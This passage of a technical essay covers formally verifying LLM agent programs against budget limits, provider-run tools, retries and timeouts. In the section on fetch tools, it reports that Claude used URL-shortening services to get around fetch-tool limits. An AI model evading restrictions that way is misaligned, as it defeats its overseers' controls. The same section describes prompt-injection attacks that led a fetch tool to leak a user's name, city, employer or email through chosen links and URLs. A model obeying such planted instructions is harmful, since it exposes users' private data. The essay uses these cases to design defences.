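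The earlier of these is *Mind the Gap*, in which Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work, each requiring at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 were open to such a fault, because one tool call reads something and a later one depends on it not having changed. They counted opportunities for faults, not successful attacks.

The defences helped only a little. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent produced. Combining two tools into one shortened the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in a simulated Slack workspace. With all the defences together, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%.

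Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the model was deciding what to do. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks at it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten agents failed both when data such as prices changed and when something such as a one-time password expired. Seven also clicked on the wrong thing when the layout changed. The other three selected buttons through the page's underlying structure instead of by their position on the screen.

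These failures are consistent with the arbitrary-return abstraction. In the ticket example, the model compares the price with $600, but a havoc proof doesn't rely on this comparison, since it must hold even if the model requests the purchase at any price. A proof that the agent never pays more than $600 therefore requires the agent program to check the price itself. That check can fail in the same way as the model's, because the price may change after the program checks it and before the program clicks.

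The Agent SDK lets a developer set a maximum cost for a session, but it compares spending with the maximum only after a response arrives. Anthropic says the total can exceed the maximum by the cost of that response, plus whatever any running subagents (helper agents) spend before they stop, and advises developers to leave headroom. A proof that relied on this setting to show that spending never exceeds the maximum would therefore be wrong.

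### Checking again at the moment of use

An agent program can reduce the danger by checking again just before it acts. Jiang and colleagues added a monitor to one of the browser agents. The monitor records changes to the page while the model is deciding and cancels the action if it finds any. Without the monitor, the agent failed all 14 test cases, with or without a warning in the prompt. With the monitor, it failed none of them over ten runs each. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, while the model's decision took 5 to 15 seconds.

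The monitor can cancel actions because of harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, and it leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. An attacker would find this gap hard to hit, but a safety proof must cover every possible timing, including a price change during the gap.

Ordinary tests can understate the risk of such gaps. In a database experiment, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of protecting 16 operations, such as deleting files and granting access rights. One program read the current state, checked it, and then wrote its change in a separate step. When other users made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of this program's attempts were unsafe. When the researchers forced another user's change to happen between the check and the write, 45.5% were unsafe, the same proportion as with no check.

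The solution is to combine the check and the write into one indivisible operation. A database can do this with a conditional write, which makes a change only if some condition holds at that moment. For the refund agent, the write would add *a* to *spent* only if *spent* + *a* is at most 100.

A common strict check gives each record a version number that goes up with every change, and rejects the write if the number has changed since the program read the record. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, this prevented every unsafe write covered by the stated safety conditions, but it also blocked 80% of attempts in which the other user's change was harmless. A more precise check, which tests the safety condition directly, prevented the same unsafe writes and blocked none of the harmless cases.

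However, a precise condition protects only against the hazards someone thought to include. The researchers tried five that their conditions didn't mention, and the conditions stopped none of them. In one, the program deleted a file just after another job had started using it. A different table recorded that use, but adding the table to the condition was not enough when the two operations overlapped, because the deletion could still see the older data. The researchers fixed this by making both operations acquire the same lock, which only one can hold at a time. This raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The extra time hardly matters, but the developer has to identify every relevant fact and make every program that changes it use the lock.

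The experiment also includes a mistake that havoc would expose. In one setup, the model included the record's version number in its reply, and the database compared that number with the current one. Across three models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a model sometimes wrote the wrong number and it happened to match the new version. The worst of the three, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. When the program stored the version number itself, there were no unsafe writes. A proof would have found the problem without any experiment, because havoc allows a number from the model's reply to equal the current version every time, so the comparison offers no protection.

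In a program with a single thread, a check after the call can protect against callbacks. The refund agent can copy *spent* into a private variable *before*, make the call, and stop if *spent* no longer equals *before*. In the proof, the call may now set *spent* to any value. If the program continues, then *spent* = *before* = *paid*, so the invariant is true again. The check would catch start_new_day. The proof still assumes that the call cannot change *before* and makes no payments of its own. The check also stops the program for harmless changes, such as a function that raises *spent* by $10 to keep some money in reserve.

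A database transaction can undo a write, but not an email or a bank transfer. *Atomix* (2026) addresses this by recording what a group of tool calls reads and what effects it may have, and by controlling when those effects become permanent. The tools work unmodified as long as every call passes through Atomix's adapters. A proof that used Atomix would have to assume that every call does, much as Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity.

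### Stating what others may change

If other programs share the state, the proof can use rely-guarantee reasoning to specify which changes they may make. For each program, the verifier states a rely condition, which describes the changes others may make at any moment, and a guarantee, which describes the changes the program itself makes. Each program's guarantee must satisfy the rely conditions of all the others. A program may use a fact only if the fact is stable, meaning it remains true after any change the rely condition allows.

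In the earlier example, two refund agents share a database. If each relies on the other never lowering *spent*, the equation *left* = 100 − *spent* is not stable, because the other agent may raise *spent* during the call. The weaker statement *left* ≥ 100 − *spent* is stable but doesn't help, because it allows *left* to be larger than the real remaining budget. The proof therefore fails where the real program can overspend.

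To fix the program, let each agent reserve the money before paying it:

```
reply := call_model(prompt)
if reply is refund(a), where a is a whole number and a ≥ 0
then
    in one indivisible step:
        reserved := (spent + a ≤ 100)
        if reserved then spent := spent + a
    if reserved then pay(a)
```

Each agent has its own variable *reserved*. For the proof, let *owed*₁ and *owed*₂ be the amounts that the two agents have reserved but not yet paid. The invariant is

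*paid* + *owed*₁ + *owed*₂ = *spent* ≤ 100, with *owed*₁ ≥ 0 and *owed*₂ ≥ 0.

All these amounts start at 0. When the first agent reserves *a*, both *spent* and *owed*₁ rise by *a*, and the test ensures that *spent* stays at or below 100. When it pays, *owed*₁ falls by *a* and *paid* rises by *a*, so the sum is unchanged. The same is true of the second agent. Each agent relies on the other not to change its *owed* amount and to preserve the invariant. Since neither *owed* amount is negative, *paid* is at most *spent* and never exceeds 100.

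In this proof, a model call can give *reply* any value and also allows any number of changes that satisfy the rely condition. This is more permissive than the arbitrary-return abstraction, which doesn't allow *spent* to change, but far less permissive than havoc on *spent*, which would make the budget test useless.

The method depends on everyone keeping to the agreement. If an employee resets *spent* in the database by hand, the proof no longer applies. Drossopoulou and colleagues call rely-guarantee reasoning cooperative for this reason, and contrast it with their own method, which makes no assumptions about what the outside code contains.

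### Limiting what the call can reach

Their method relies on capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and give the holder the right to use it. Code cannot forge a reference, so it can affect an object only if someone has given it a way to reach that object. In their shop example, the question is whether the buyer's unknown code can obtain the key to the shop's account.

The logic formalizes this as protection. The key is *protected from* an object if that object is not the key and no outside object reachable from it has a field that points directly to the key. The key is *protected* if no outside object that the running method can reach has such a field and, when outside code is running, the key is not among the arguments that code received.

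The shop's guarantee then takes the form of a scoped invariant. For any account and any amount *b*, the statement is:

the account's key is protected, and the account's balance is at least *b*.

If this is true at some point while outside code is running, it must be true whenever outside code runs, until the current call returns. The guarantee has to end there because control may then return to someone who legitimately holds the key, and a permanent guarantee would rule out all future withdrawals.

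To establish the invariant, the verifier checks every public method of the module that contains the shop and its accounts. The transfer method passes because it takes money out only if the caller supplies the right key. If the key is protected from everything the caller supplies, the caller cannot have supplied it, so the balance does not fall. For the same reason, a method passes if it checks the old key before replacing it. The faulty method fails because it lets anyone replace the key, and the new key may be one the buyer already holds.

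To verify the call in which the shop asks the buyer to pay, the verifier must show that the key is protected from the buyer, the account and the price, which are the objects involved in the call. We assume that the key is protected from the buyer before the sale. The price is only a number. The account contains the key, but everything reachable from the account belongs to the shop's own module or is a plain value, so no outside object gains a reference to the key. The invariant therefore holds when the buyer's code starts and when it finishes. If the balance before the call is *b*, the balance afterwards is at least *b*. Drossopoulou and colleagues prove that their logic is sound, and they used the proof assistant Coq to check the proof for a correct version of the module.

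The refund agent can use the same idea by keeping *spent* as a private variable in a module with one public method, which tests a refund, adds it to *spent* and then pays it. The method preserves the invariant *paid* ≤ *spent* ≤ 100, so the company never pays more than $100, no matter how many times the language model library calls the method during a single model call. If start_new_day were also a public method, it would fail the check, because it can lower *spent* below *paid*.

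Drossopoulou and colleagues describe earlier work by Cassez and colleagues, which replaces every outside call with a procedure that may invoke any of the module's public methods any number of times. Applied to a model call, this abstraction would cover callbacks as well as arbitrary replies.

Updating *spent* before paying prevents the method from handling a second refund request with an outdated value. Suppose the payment service notifies the customer's server before the payment function returns, and the notification triggers another refund request. If the method paid first, it would handle the second request using the old value of *spent*. Starting from *spent* = 0, a refund of $100 could trigger another refund of $100 before the program had recorded either.

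These guarantees depend on the programming language. Drossopoulou and colleagues use a small language with private fields, unforgeable references and no global methods that any code can call. It runs one step at a time and has no exceptions. Python offers much weaker protection, because any code can usually import another module and reassign its variables. In C, a single faulty write anywhere in the program can overwrite a verified module's data. *Sound Modular Verification of C Code Executing in an Unverified Context* (Agten, Jacobs and Piessens, 2015) addresses this problem by combining protected memory with checks that run whenever control passes between verified and unverified code.

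If the programming language can't protect *spent*, the operating system can. The developer can run the language model library and its tools in one process and the budget module in another, and have the two exchange only messages. The operating system keeps their memory separate, so code in the library's process can't write to *spent*. WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolated modules, offers similar protection within a single process. Drossopoulou and colleagues cite a proof by Rao and colleagues that hostile WebAssembly code can affect other modules only through the functions those modules export.

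Isolation adds the operating system or the WebAssembly runtime to the trusted base, and the developer has to turn direct function calls into messages and check those messages on arrival. Isolation protects only what the isolated code cannot reach by other means. If *spent* is in a database and the library's process has the database password, any tool in that process can set *spent* to 0.

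## Tools that the model provider runs inside the call

Isolating the language model library protects *spent*, but it doesn't protect the company's bank account from tools that run on the provider's servers. The agent program enables such a tool by listing it in the request, sometimes with an access token for an outside service. The tool can then act before the program receives a reply.

### Where the check falls

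Suppose the agent program runs the refund tool itself. Events then happen in this order:

1. The program sends the prompt and a description of the tool.
2. The model requests a refund of $80, and the call returns.
3. The program checks the request against the budget.
4. The program pays or refuses.
5. The program reports the result to the model in a new call.

With a provider-run tool, the order is different:

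1. The program sends the prompt, the address of a payment server and an access token for it.
2. The model requests a refund of $80.
3. The provider's software passes the request to the payment server, which pays.
4. The provider's software shows the result to the model, which may request more tools.
5. The call returns, and the program has its first chance to check anything.

Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists web search, web fetch (which retrieves a given page) and code execution among the tools that run on Anthropic's servers. Tools that run shell commands, edit files or control a browser run in the developer's own application. Anthropic says that a server tool has usually finished running by the time the application sees the request for it, and that one model call can include several searches or code executions.

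Remote tool servers let a model use almost any online service within a single call. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025), which announced support for these servers, shows a single request that puts a skin-care product in a shopping cart. It lists PayPal, Stripe and Square among the companies with servers. According to OpenAI's current guide, OpenAI's software gets a list of tools from the server, calls the ones the model chooses and adds their output to the model's context.

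Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that if the model requests a provider-run tool together with one of the developer's own tools, the call returns before the provider-run tool starts. The program can then inspect the pending request and abandon the conversation if the request is unacceptable. But the model decides whether to request both tools together, so a proof can't assume the program will get this chance.

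### How $180 leaves a $100 budget

Suppose the developer connects the refund agent to a remote payment server so that the model can look up past refunds. The developer does not notice that the server also has a tool for issuing refunds.

```
spent := 0
repeat
    reply := call_model(prompt, remote = payment_server)
    (test the reply, pay, and update spent as before)
```

During the first call, the model uses the remote tool to refund $80, then returns `refund(100)`. The variable `spent` is still 0, so the reply passes the test and the program pays another $100.

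| Moment | *spent* | Paid by the program | Paid by the remote tool | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When the call returns | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| After the program pays | 100 | 100 | 80 | 180 |

At the start of every round, *spent* equals the total that the program has paid and is at most 100, so the program's bookkeeping is correct. But the company's limit applies to the combined payments of the program and the tool, which total 180.

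Because the abstract call makes no payments, a verifier would still prove that *paid* = *spent*, although *paid* no longer measures all the money that has left the account.

With the tool connected, the proof shows only that the total is at most 100 + *remote*. The model can use the tool repeatedly in every round, so *remote* has no limit.

### Why a record of the tool call is not a check

The response includes a record of the remote payment. OpenAI and Anthropic both return the arguments that the model sent to a remote tool and the tool's output. The program could read this record and add the $80 to *spent* before testing the reply. It would then reject refund(100), because the total would be $180.

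This repair fails if the payments happen in the opposite order. Suppose the program pays $100 in the first round and the remote tool pays $80 during the second call. The record then correctly shows that the company has already exceeded its limit. The tool could also refund $180 at once, before the program has paid anything.

A check runs before the payment and can prevent it, whereas a record can only lead the program to stop afterwards. Stopping is worthwhile because it prevents further losses in later rounds, but a safety property that has been violated stays violated even if someone notices and corrects the problem.

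The record may also be incomplete or wrong. To save output tokens, developers using a recent version of Anthropic's web search can leave out searches whose results a completed code execution has already used, though these are included by default. For a remote tool, the record contains whatever the remote server returned, so a faulty server could pay a refund and report the refund as declined.

### What the tools can change

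Some provider-run tools are harmless to the refund proof, while others can break it with a single call.

| What the tool does | Example | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up information without contacting outsiders | Search over documents stored with the provider | Only the model's replies |
| Sends requests to a third party | Web search and web fetch | Confidentiality |
| Changes files in a container, an isolated environment for running code | Code execution | Any program that later reads the files |
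| Changes an outside account | A remote payment tool | Limits on payments and other actions |

A pure lookup is harmless because it affects only the model's reply, but a tool that only reads can still send information out. Google Cloud tells customers that turning on web search for Claude lets the model send queries derived from their request to a third-party search service. Suppose the company requires that no customer's name reach outsiders. A search for "Maria Lopez refund complaint" breaks this rule even if it finds nothing and the model then returns refund(0).

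Fetching a page also sends a message, because the URL can contain data. OpenAI describes a web page containing instructions for a model to look up a customer in a company's private database and put the customer's email address in a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the email address, even though the database tool and the fetch tool can only read. OpenAI recommends collecting the public facts in a first request with web search but no database access, then passing them to a second request with database access but no web access. The program must also keep the second reply out of any later request with web access.

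To make such leaks harder, Anthropic allowed its fetch tool to open only addresses that had appeared in the conversation, so the model couldn't build one out of private data. Willison (2026) reports how Ayush Paul got around this restriction in Claude's chat application. The tool could also follow links on pages it had fetched, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions telling the assistant to find its user's profile by clicking through the letters of the user's name. The sequence of clicks revealed the name, and the attack also extracted the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

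A choice among 26 links can convey up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits per click. Removing those links makes the attack much harder, but any choice between permitted addresses can still convey information. If an attacker controls eight pages in the search results, the model's choice of which to open can convey up to three bits.

Developers can also restrict the web tools to certain domains or block others. For web fetch, Anthropic compares only the domain, so an entry that includes a path never matches. Blocking "example.com/upload", for example, has no effect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

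Files in a container are usually less of a problem. Anthropic reuses a container and keeps its files if the program sends the container's ID with its next request. OpenAI can continue from a stored response if the program supplies the response's ID. Files and stored conversations can influence later replies, but, like other hidden state, they don't invalidate a safety proof as long as only the model reads them. But if the refund agent downloads a spreadsheet of approved refunds from the container, the proof must treat the spreadsheet's contents as arbitrary.

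Code in a container can do more if it has network access. MintMCP's *Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a page from a company that sells access controls for agents, states that Anthropic's cloud containers for hosted agents have unrestricted outgoing access by default. A developer may also enable code execution without asking for it by name, because versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools from February 2026 onwards run code internally to filter results unless the developer restricts them to direct calls.

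### Approval settings and their defaults

Whether a tool waits for permission depends on the product. Anthropic's *MCP connector* covers remote servers in the Messages API, the interface through which a program sends Claude individual requests. Anthropic's *Permission policies* covers Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent's whole loop. Together with OpenAI's guide, they give these defaults as of December 2026:

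| Product and type of tool | Default | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API, remote servers | Each call waits for approval | Skip approval for some or all tools |
| Anthropic Messages API, remote servers | Every tool on the server is available, with no approval step described | Disable individual tools |
| Anthropic Managed Agents, built-in tools | Calls run automatically | Require approval, disable tools, or let Anthropic's server judge each call |
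| Anthropic Managed Agents, remote servers | Each call waits for approval | Skip approval, disable tools, or let Anthropic's server judge each call |

By default, Anthropic's Managed Agents requires approval before running tools on remote servers, but its Messages API does not. A developer who moves the refund agent from Managed Agents to the Messages API could therefore lose the approval step without noticing. For the Messages API, Anthropic recommends disabling tools that change or delete things if the developer wants a person to confirm such actions. Web search, one of the built-in tools in Managed Agents, is on by default.

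OpenAI's first code sample turns approval off because it connects only to a public documentation server. Another sample, which reads a Google calendar, also turns approval off. A developer who copies either one and substitutes a payment server's address recreates the $180 problem.

### Disabling tools

The simplest fix is to leave the dangerous tool out of the request. If a remote server offers both useful and dangerous tools, listing the tools the model may use is safer than listing the ones it may not. If the developer disables a tool called issue_refund and the server's owner later renames it create_refund, Anthropic makes the renamed tool available by default and returns no error about the setting for the old name. If the developer had enabled only find_refund, the renamed tool would have stayed off.

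Since September 2026, Anthropic has offered a beta feature that freezes a server's list of tools, including their names, descriptions and input formats. This stops new tools from appearing, but the server can still change what it does when it receives a call. For example, the tool find_refund could start issuing refunds. OpenAI also warns that remote servers may change their tools' behaviour unexpectedly.

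### Approving each call

An approval step turns the tool request back into part of the return value. With OpenAI's default setting, the call returns a request for approval that includes the tool's name and arguments. The agent program can then test it like any other refund:

```
if the reply asks to run remote_refund(a),
   where a is a whole number, a ≥ 0, and spent + a ≤ 100
then
    spent := spent + a
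    approve the request
else
    refuse the request
```

Here *paid* includes refunds by either route. The program adds the amount to *spent* before it approves the request, so *paid* ≤ *spent* ≤ 100 remains true while the payment is pending. If the model generates two requests for refunds of $80 each, the program approves the first and refuses the second.

The proof now assumes that the provider waits for approval, sends exactly the arguments it displayed and runs the tool only once. It also assumes that the remote tool pays the amount in its argument. OpenAI states that each approval applies to one tool call, but the program can't verify this itself.

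The program still needs its own test even if a person approves each request. Someone who sees one request at a time might approve $80 in the morning and another $80 in the afternoon, even if the total exceeds the limit. A proof that makes no assumptions about this person must hold for any answer they give, so the code has to enforce the limit.

The same applies when Anthropic's server checks each tool call under the "auto" setting. The server uses the context, including earlier calls and what the user has asked for, to decide whether to run the tool, deny the call or ask for approval. Anthropic warns that if a developer passes on text from an untrusted person as a user message, the server treats it as the developer's intent and may allow a call it would otherwise deny. The check may stop many harmful calls, but there is no guarantee about which ones, so a proof must assume that any of them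 could run.

### Running the tools from the verified program

The agent program can also connect to the remote server directly. Anthropic supplies functions that convert a remote server's tools into tools that the developer's application runs. The provider then never receives the payment token, and the program receives every refund request before it is carried out.

Anthropic's sample code passes the converted tools to its Tool Runner, which would run a refund before the budget test, so a hand-written loop is safer. Each tool call also requires another exchange with the provider, which takes time.

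Companies can similarly control search themselves. Anthropic describes how companies using its Cowork and Code products can connect the model to a search index inside their own network. Queries then don't have to go to an outside search company, although the model provider still sees them as part of the conversation.

### Limiting credentials at the receiving service

The payment service can enforce a limit no matter which computer sends the request. If the access token permits only reading, the service rejects a refund even if the provider's software forwards it without approval. If the token permits payments, the service can limit the total amount paid.

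Suppose the company limits the remote tool to $40 in total and lowers the agent program's own limit to $60. Then *own* ≤ 60 and *remote* ≤ 40, so total payments never exceed $100.

Tokens often permit more than the tools need. OpenAI's connectors, which it no longer supports for models released after September 1, 2026, are built-in links to services such as Gmail and Dropbox. The listed Gmail tools only read messages and profile information, but searching for messages requires a permission called gmail.modify. A company that uses the Gmail connector must therefore trust OpenAI to use the token only for the listed tools, or find a way to obtain a narrower one.

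### Allowing every permitted effect in the proof

If the provider-run tool has to stay, the proof can include its effects. The abstract call then becomes

(*s*, *w*) → (*v*, *s*, *w′*, *e*),

for every *v* in *T* and every *w′* and *e* that permitted actions can produce. A permitted action is anything that the enabled tools can do with the credentials they have. The call may perform any number of these actions in any order, and then return any value.

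For the refund agent with the split budget, the invariant is

*own* = *spent*, 0 ≤ *spent* ≤ 60, and 0 ≤ *remote* ≤ 40.

The abstract call can now raise *remote*, but the payment service keeps it at or below 40. The call leaves *own* and *spent* unchanged. When the program pays, *remote* stays the same and the program's test keeps *spent* at or below 60. By induction, the total never exceeds $100. If the token has no limit, the proof correctly fails.

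The proof holds only if the list of permitted actions covers everything the tools can do. If the payment service adds a $10 voucher to every refund and the limit includes vouchers, the list must include the vouchers. If the service pays refunds overnight, the payment may happen after the call has returned, so the proof must allow for the payment at any later time.

The proof should treat the arguments as unrestricted, like the replies. For many tools, Anthropic can guarantee that the arguments fit a declared format, but it can't do so for tools on remote servers. The proof should therefore allow for negative or malformed payment amounts, unless the payment service rejects them.

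A proof that allowed every permitted fetch would also have exposed the weakness that Paul used. According to Anthropic's earlier documentation, the fetch tool could open addresses from previous fetch results, so the proof would have included a run in which the model spelled out a name by following links, however unlikely that seemed.

### What the customer can check

A company can check which tools its requests enable, which approval settings they use and which tokens they contain. It can also test a token by using it to attempt a forbidden refund directly at the payment service.

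The caller can't inspect the provider's servers, so it has to trust the provider's claims that no unlisted tool runs, that the approval step works, that domain filters apply to every request and that containers are isolated from one another. Tests can reveal failures, but they can't establish that the provider's software always behaves this way. These assumptions belong in the trusted base, and Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity is an assumption of the same kind.

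The payment service's account statement gives the company independent evidence of what was paid. If the statement shows $180 in refunds and the agent program has recorded only $100, the other $80 went out by another route. This comparison works even if the provider's response omitted the tool call, but it finds the payment only after the money has gone. A spending limit at the payment service can stop the payment, even if the model provider's software fails.

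## Calls that fail, pause, repeat or never return

The refund proof assumes that every model call returns a value. Real calls can also fail, stop halfway, time out or hang, and many libraries automatically retry a failed call. Any of these attempts may already have moved money.

### How a call can end

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven reasons why Claude may stop generating, such as finishing its answer, reaching a length limit or refusing. All seven come with the web's standard success code, 200. Errors are separate and have codes in the 400s or 500s. A program can meet eight kinds of outcome:

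| Outcome | Does "any value of *T*" include it? | What the program usually does next |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reply | Yes, if it fits the declared type | Checks it and acts on it |
| Cut-off reply | Yes if *T* is all text, but perhaps not if *T* is a structured format | Asks again with a higher limit, or asks for the rest |
| Refusal | Yes if *T* is all text, but perhaps not if *T* is a structured format | Tries another model or gives up |
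| Paused turn | Only if *T* includes unfinished replies | Sends the reply back so that the model can continue |
| Reported error | No | Tries again, then runs its error-handling code |
| Broken stream | No, although the part that arrived may look like a value | Keeps the finished parts or starts again |
| Timeout | No | Tries again, then runs its error-handling code |
| No return | No | Waits |

Cut-off and refused replies are easy to overlook because they arrive like any other reply. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a feature that makes Claude's replies follow a declared format, but a refusal or a cut-off reply may not match it. Even a normal reply can differ from the format in capitalization. Suppose the format allows only "Approve refund" and "Reject refund", and the program pays the refund unless the reply is exactly "Reject refund". If the model returns "Reject Refund", the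 program pays, and a verifier that considered only the two declared values would miss the error.

The format can't enforce a minimum amount either. If a developer declares that a refund must be at least 0, most of Anthropic's library functions replace this condition with a note in the field's description, and some of them then check the reply against the original condition. A proof that covers only refunds of at least 0 relies on that check. It is safer to let *T* be all text and verify the code that interprets it.

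A complete reply can also be empty. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes ends its turn without any content, typically after a tool result. If *T* is a list of content blocks, havoc can return the empty list, so the verifier would catch code that reads the first block without checking that it exists.

A turn can pause when the model uses tools that the provider runs. Anthropic runs these tools in a loop on its servers, and by default a call returns an unfinished reply after ten iterations. To resume the turn, the program sends the reply back unchanged, with the same tools enabled. Anthropic explains that the last tool request in a paused reply may not have run yet, in which case it runs as soon as the turn resumes. Resuming a turn can therefore trigger a payment. Starting again from the original prompt may be worse, because the model may repeat payments it has already made.

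In a proof, each continuation is a separate model call with its own return value and effects. A turn can pause repeatedly, so Anthropic recommends limiting the number of continuations. Its sample code stops after five requests and returns the last reply, which may still be unfinished, so the code that receives the reply has to check whether it is complete.

A reply can also break off partway through. Providers often stream replies, sending them piece by piece as the model generates them. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* warns that a stream can fail after the program has received the success code. Anthropic ends each complete stream with a closing event, so a program can detect an incomplete reply by checking for that event. Atlassian recommends a similar check for language model calls on its Forge platform, where an interruption can also cut off the closing messages.

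According to Anthropic, when a reply breaks off partway, Claude Code runs any tool calls that arrived complete and continues from their results. Suppose the refund agent did the same, and a reply with two refund requests broke off after the first. The agent normally rejects a reply with two requests, but here it would receive only one valid request and pay it. The budget proof would still hold, because it covers a reply containing only that request.

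Most libraries limit how long a call can take, but the limit may not apply to the whole call. SoftwareMill's *Timeouts and retries* describes a ten-minute default limit in a client for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. In the client's default Java setup, this limit covers only the wait for the response headers, so a stream that stalls after they arrive could keep the program waiting forever.

### Partial and total correctness

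A program is partially correct if its result meets the requirement whenever the program finishes. It is totally correct if it also always finishes.

The refund proof holds even if a model call never returns. Suppose the third call never returns. By then the program has handled two replies, and some abstract run begins with the same two replies. The proof shows that the total stays within $100 throughout that run. The real run matches it up to the third call and makes no payments after that, so the proof covers every payment. The same argument works for any safety property of a program that runs one step at a time, as long as the call has no relevant effects of its own.

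Partial correctness alone would be too weak here, because it concerns only the final state and the refund agent's loop never ends. A program that pays $1,000 and then loops forever is partially correct for any requirement on its final state, because it never reaches one. The refund proof therefore shows that the total is within the limit at every moment.

*Specifications*, a chapter of the Dafny manual, explains how Dafny proves that a program finishes. The programmer can write a *decreases* clause, which names a quantity that shrinks with each repetition and can't shrink forever. For example, if a program calls the model at most three times, the number of tries left falls from 3 to 0. This shows that the loop ends, provided that each model call returns.

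Dafny has no code to examine for the model call, so it assumes that the call returns unless the programmer declares otherwise with `decreases *`. This declaration tells Dafny to skip the termination proof. Any method that calls the model must then have the same declaration, even if it tries only three times. Dafny doesn't allow the declaration for lemmas, which are proofs written as methods, because a lemma that called itself forever could "prove" anything.

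Declaring that a model call may never return does not weaken the refund proof. The agent's main loop runs forever, so it needs the declaration anyway. But the declaration rules out a proof that every customer gets an answer. To prove that, a developer could add a time limit that turns an endless wait into a failure. The mechanism that enforces the limit then becomes part of the trusted base.

### When other programs react to silence

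A call that never returns can cause harm if other programs depend on the one that is waiting. Suppose two refund agents share a $100 budget, and one of them locks it before calling the model. If the call never returns, the total paid stays within $100, but neither agent can pay any more refunds.

A company might make the lock expire after a minute to prevent this. But the other agent could pay $100 after the lock expires, and the delayed call could then return refund(100). If the waiting agent acts as if it still holds the lock and uses the budget it calculated before the call, the total paid reaches $200.

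Reservations cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent reserves $40 for a refund by adding it to *spent*. A provider-run tool pays the refund, but then the call hangs. A cleanup program finds the old reservation and subtracts the $40, as if the refund had not been paid. The agents can now pay the full $100 themselves, for a total of $140.

A monitoring program may also restart an agent that has stopped responding. The original refund agent keeps *spent* only in memory, so the restarted copy begins with *spent* at 0 and can pay another $100.

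The arbitrary-return abstraction misses these errors because the abstract call always returns immediately. To find them, the verifier must include the other programs and let the call last for any number of their steps, or forever. If the verifier also allows for payments by provider-run tools during the call, the proof correctly fails for the expiring lock, the cleanup program and the restart.

### Failed calls that have already acted

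A call can fail after doing what the model asked. Suppose the refund agent has access to a remote payment tool, and the model uses it to refund $40. The provider's server then fails before it finishes the reply. Anthropic's *Python SDK* explains that the library automatically repeats a request after certain errors, up to two times by default. If every attempt pays $40 and then fails, the company pays $120:

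| Attempt | Paid by the remote tool | Total paid | *spent* | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 40 | 40 | 0 | Nothing |
| First retry | 40 | 80 | 0 | Nothing |
| Second retry | 40 | 120 | 0 | One error |

The program made one call and received one error. Since *spent* is still 0, it could pay out another $100.

Other settings can make this worse. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* states that Google's Python library retries temporary errors up to four times, so five attempts could bring the total paid to $200. If a developer using Anthropic's library adds a loop that tries each call three times, the library may make three attempts per try, for a total of nine attempts and $360.

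The outcome of a call that times out is especially uncertain, because the provider may still be working after the caller stops waiting. By default, Anthropic's Python library closes the connection after ten minutes without a response and sends the request again. The model could still be using its tools for the first request when the second begins.

OpenAI offers a background mode for long tasks. It states that a background response keeps running if the connection drops, and the program can reconnect to it later. Closing the connection cancels an ordinary request, but the program must explicitly cancel a background response. Even then, the cancellation may not be final. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, reported cancelling a background response from GPT-4.1 and seeing its status change to "cancelled", but a few minutes later the status was "completed" and the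 response was there.

Libraries differ on whether to repeat a request after a timeout. SoftwareMill's client does not retry a request it has already sent, because the server may have processed it and a repeat could lead to double billing. Anthropic's library retries timeouts twice by default, according to its documentation, and Mintlify describes the same default for OpenAI's Python library. SoftwareMill, however, says that the official OpenAI and Anthropic libraries follow the same rule as its own client, so a developer who relied on that description could switch to an official library and be billed twice.

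Claude Code retries some failures up to ten times, but it stops retrying once it has received a complete block of text or a complete tool call. Anthropic says retrying then "could execute the same tool calls twice".

Repeating a model call is also less predictable than repeating an ordinary request. If a program sends the same payment instruction twice, the worst result is usually that the customer is paid twice. If it sends a model the same prompt twice, the model might refund $40 to one customer the first time and $60 to a different customer the second time.

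### Allowing every outcome in the proof

To cover these cases, the abstract call needs three possible endings. From program state *s* and outside world *w*, it can do any of the following:

- return a value: (*s*, *w*) → (*v*, *s*, *w′*, *e*), for any *v* in *T*
- fail: (*s*, *w*) → (failure, *s*, *w′*, *e*)
- never return: (*s*, *w*) → (no return, *s*, *w′*, *e*)

In each case, *w′* and *e* can result from any number of permitted tool actions. For a call that never returns, they describe what has happened so far. The program state *s* stays the same, so this version still assumes that nothing else changes *spent* during the call.

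Permitted actions can also continue after the call has failed, because the provider may still be working. The proof can handle this by treating the provider as another program running alongside the agent. The rely condition then allows the provider to take permitted actions at any time after the agent sends the request.

This abstraction covers automatic retries without describing them. Three attempts that each pay $40 count as three permitted payments, unless a spending limit rules them out. The earlier budget split of $40 for the remote tool and $60 for the program still works for every outcome, because the payment service applies its limit to all attempts together, including any that continue after a timeout.

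The proof can rule out effects for some failures. Anthropic states that its network provider, Cloudflare, rejects oversized requests before they reach Anthropic's servers, so no tool has run when this error occurs. After a general internal server error, a tool may have run. It is always sound to assume that any failed call may have had effects, but the program may then have to hold back money it could safely have spent.

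### Handling uncertain outcomes

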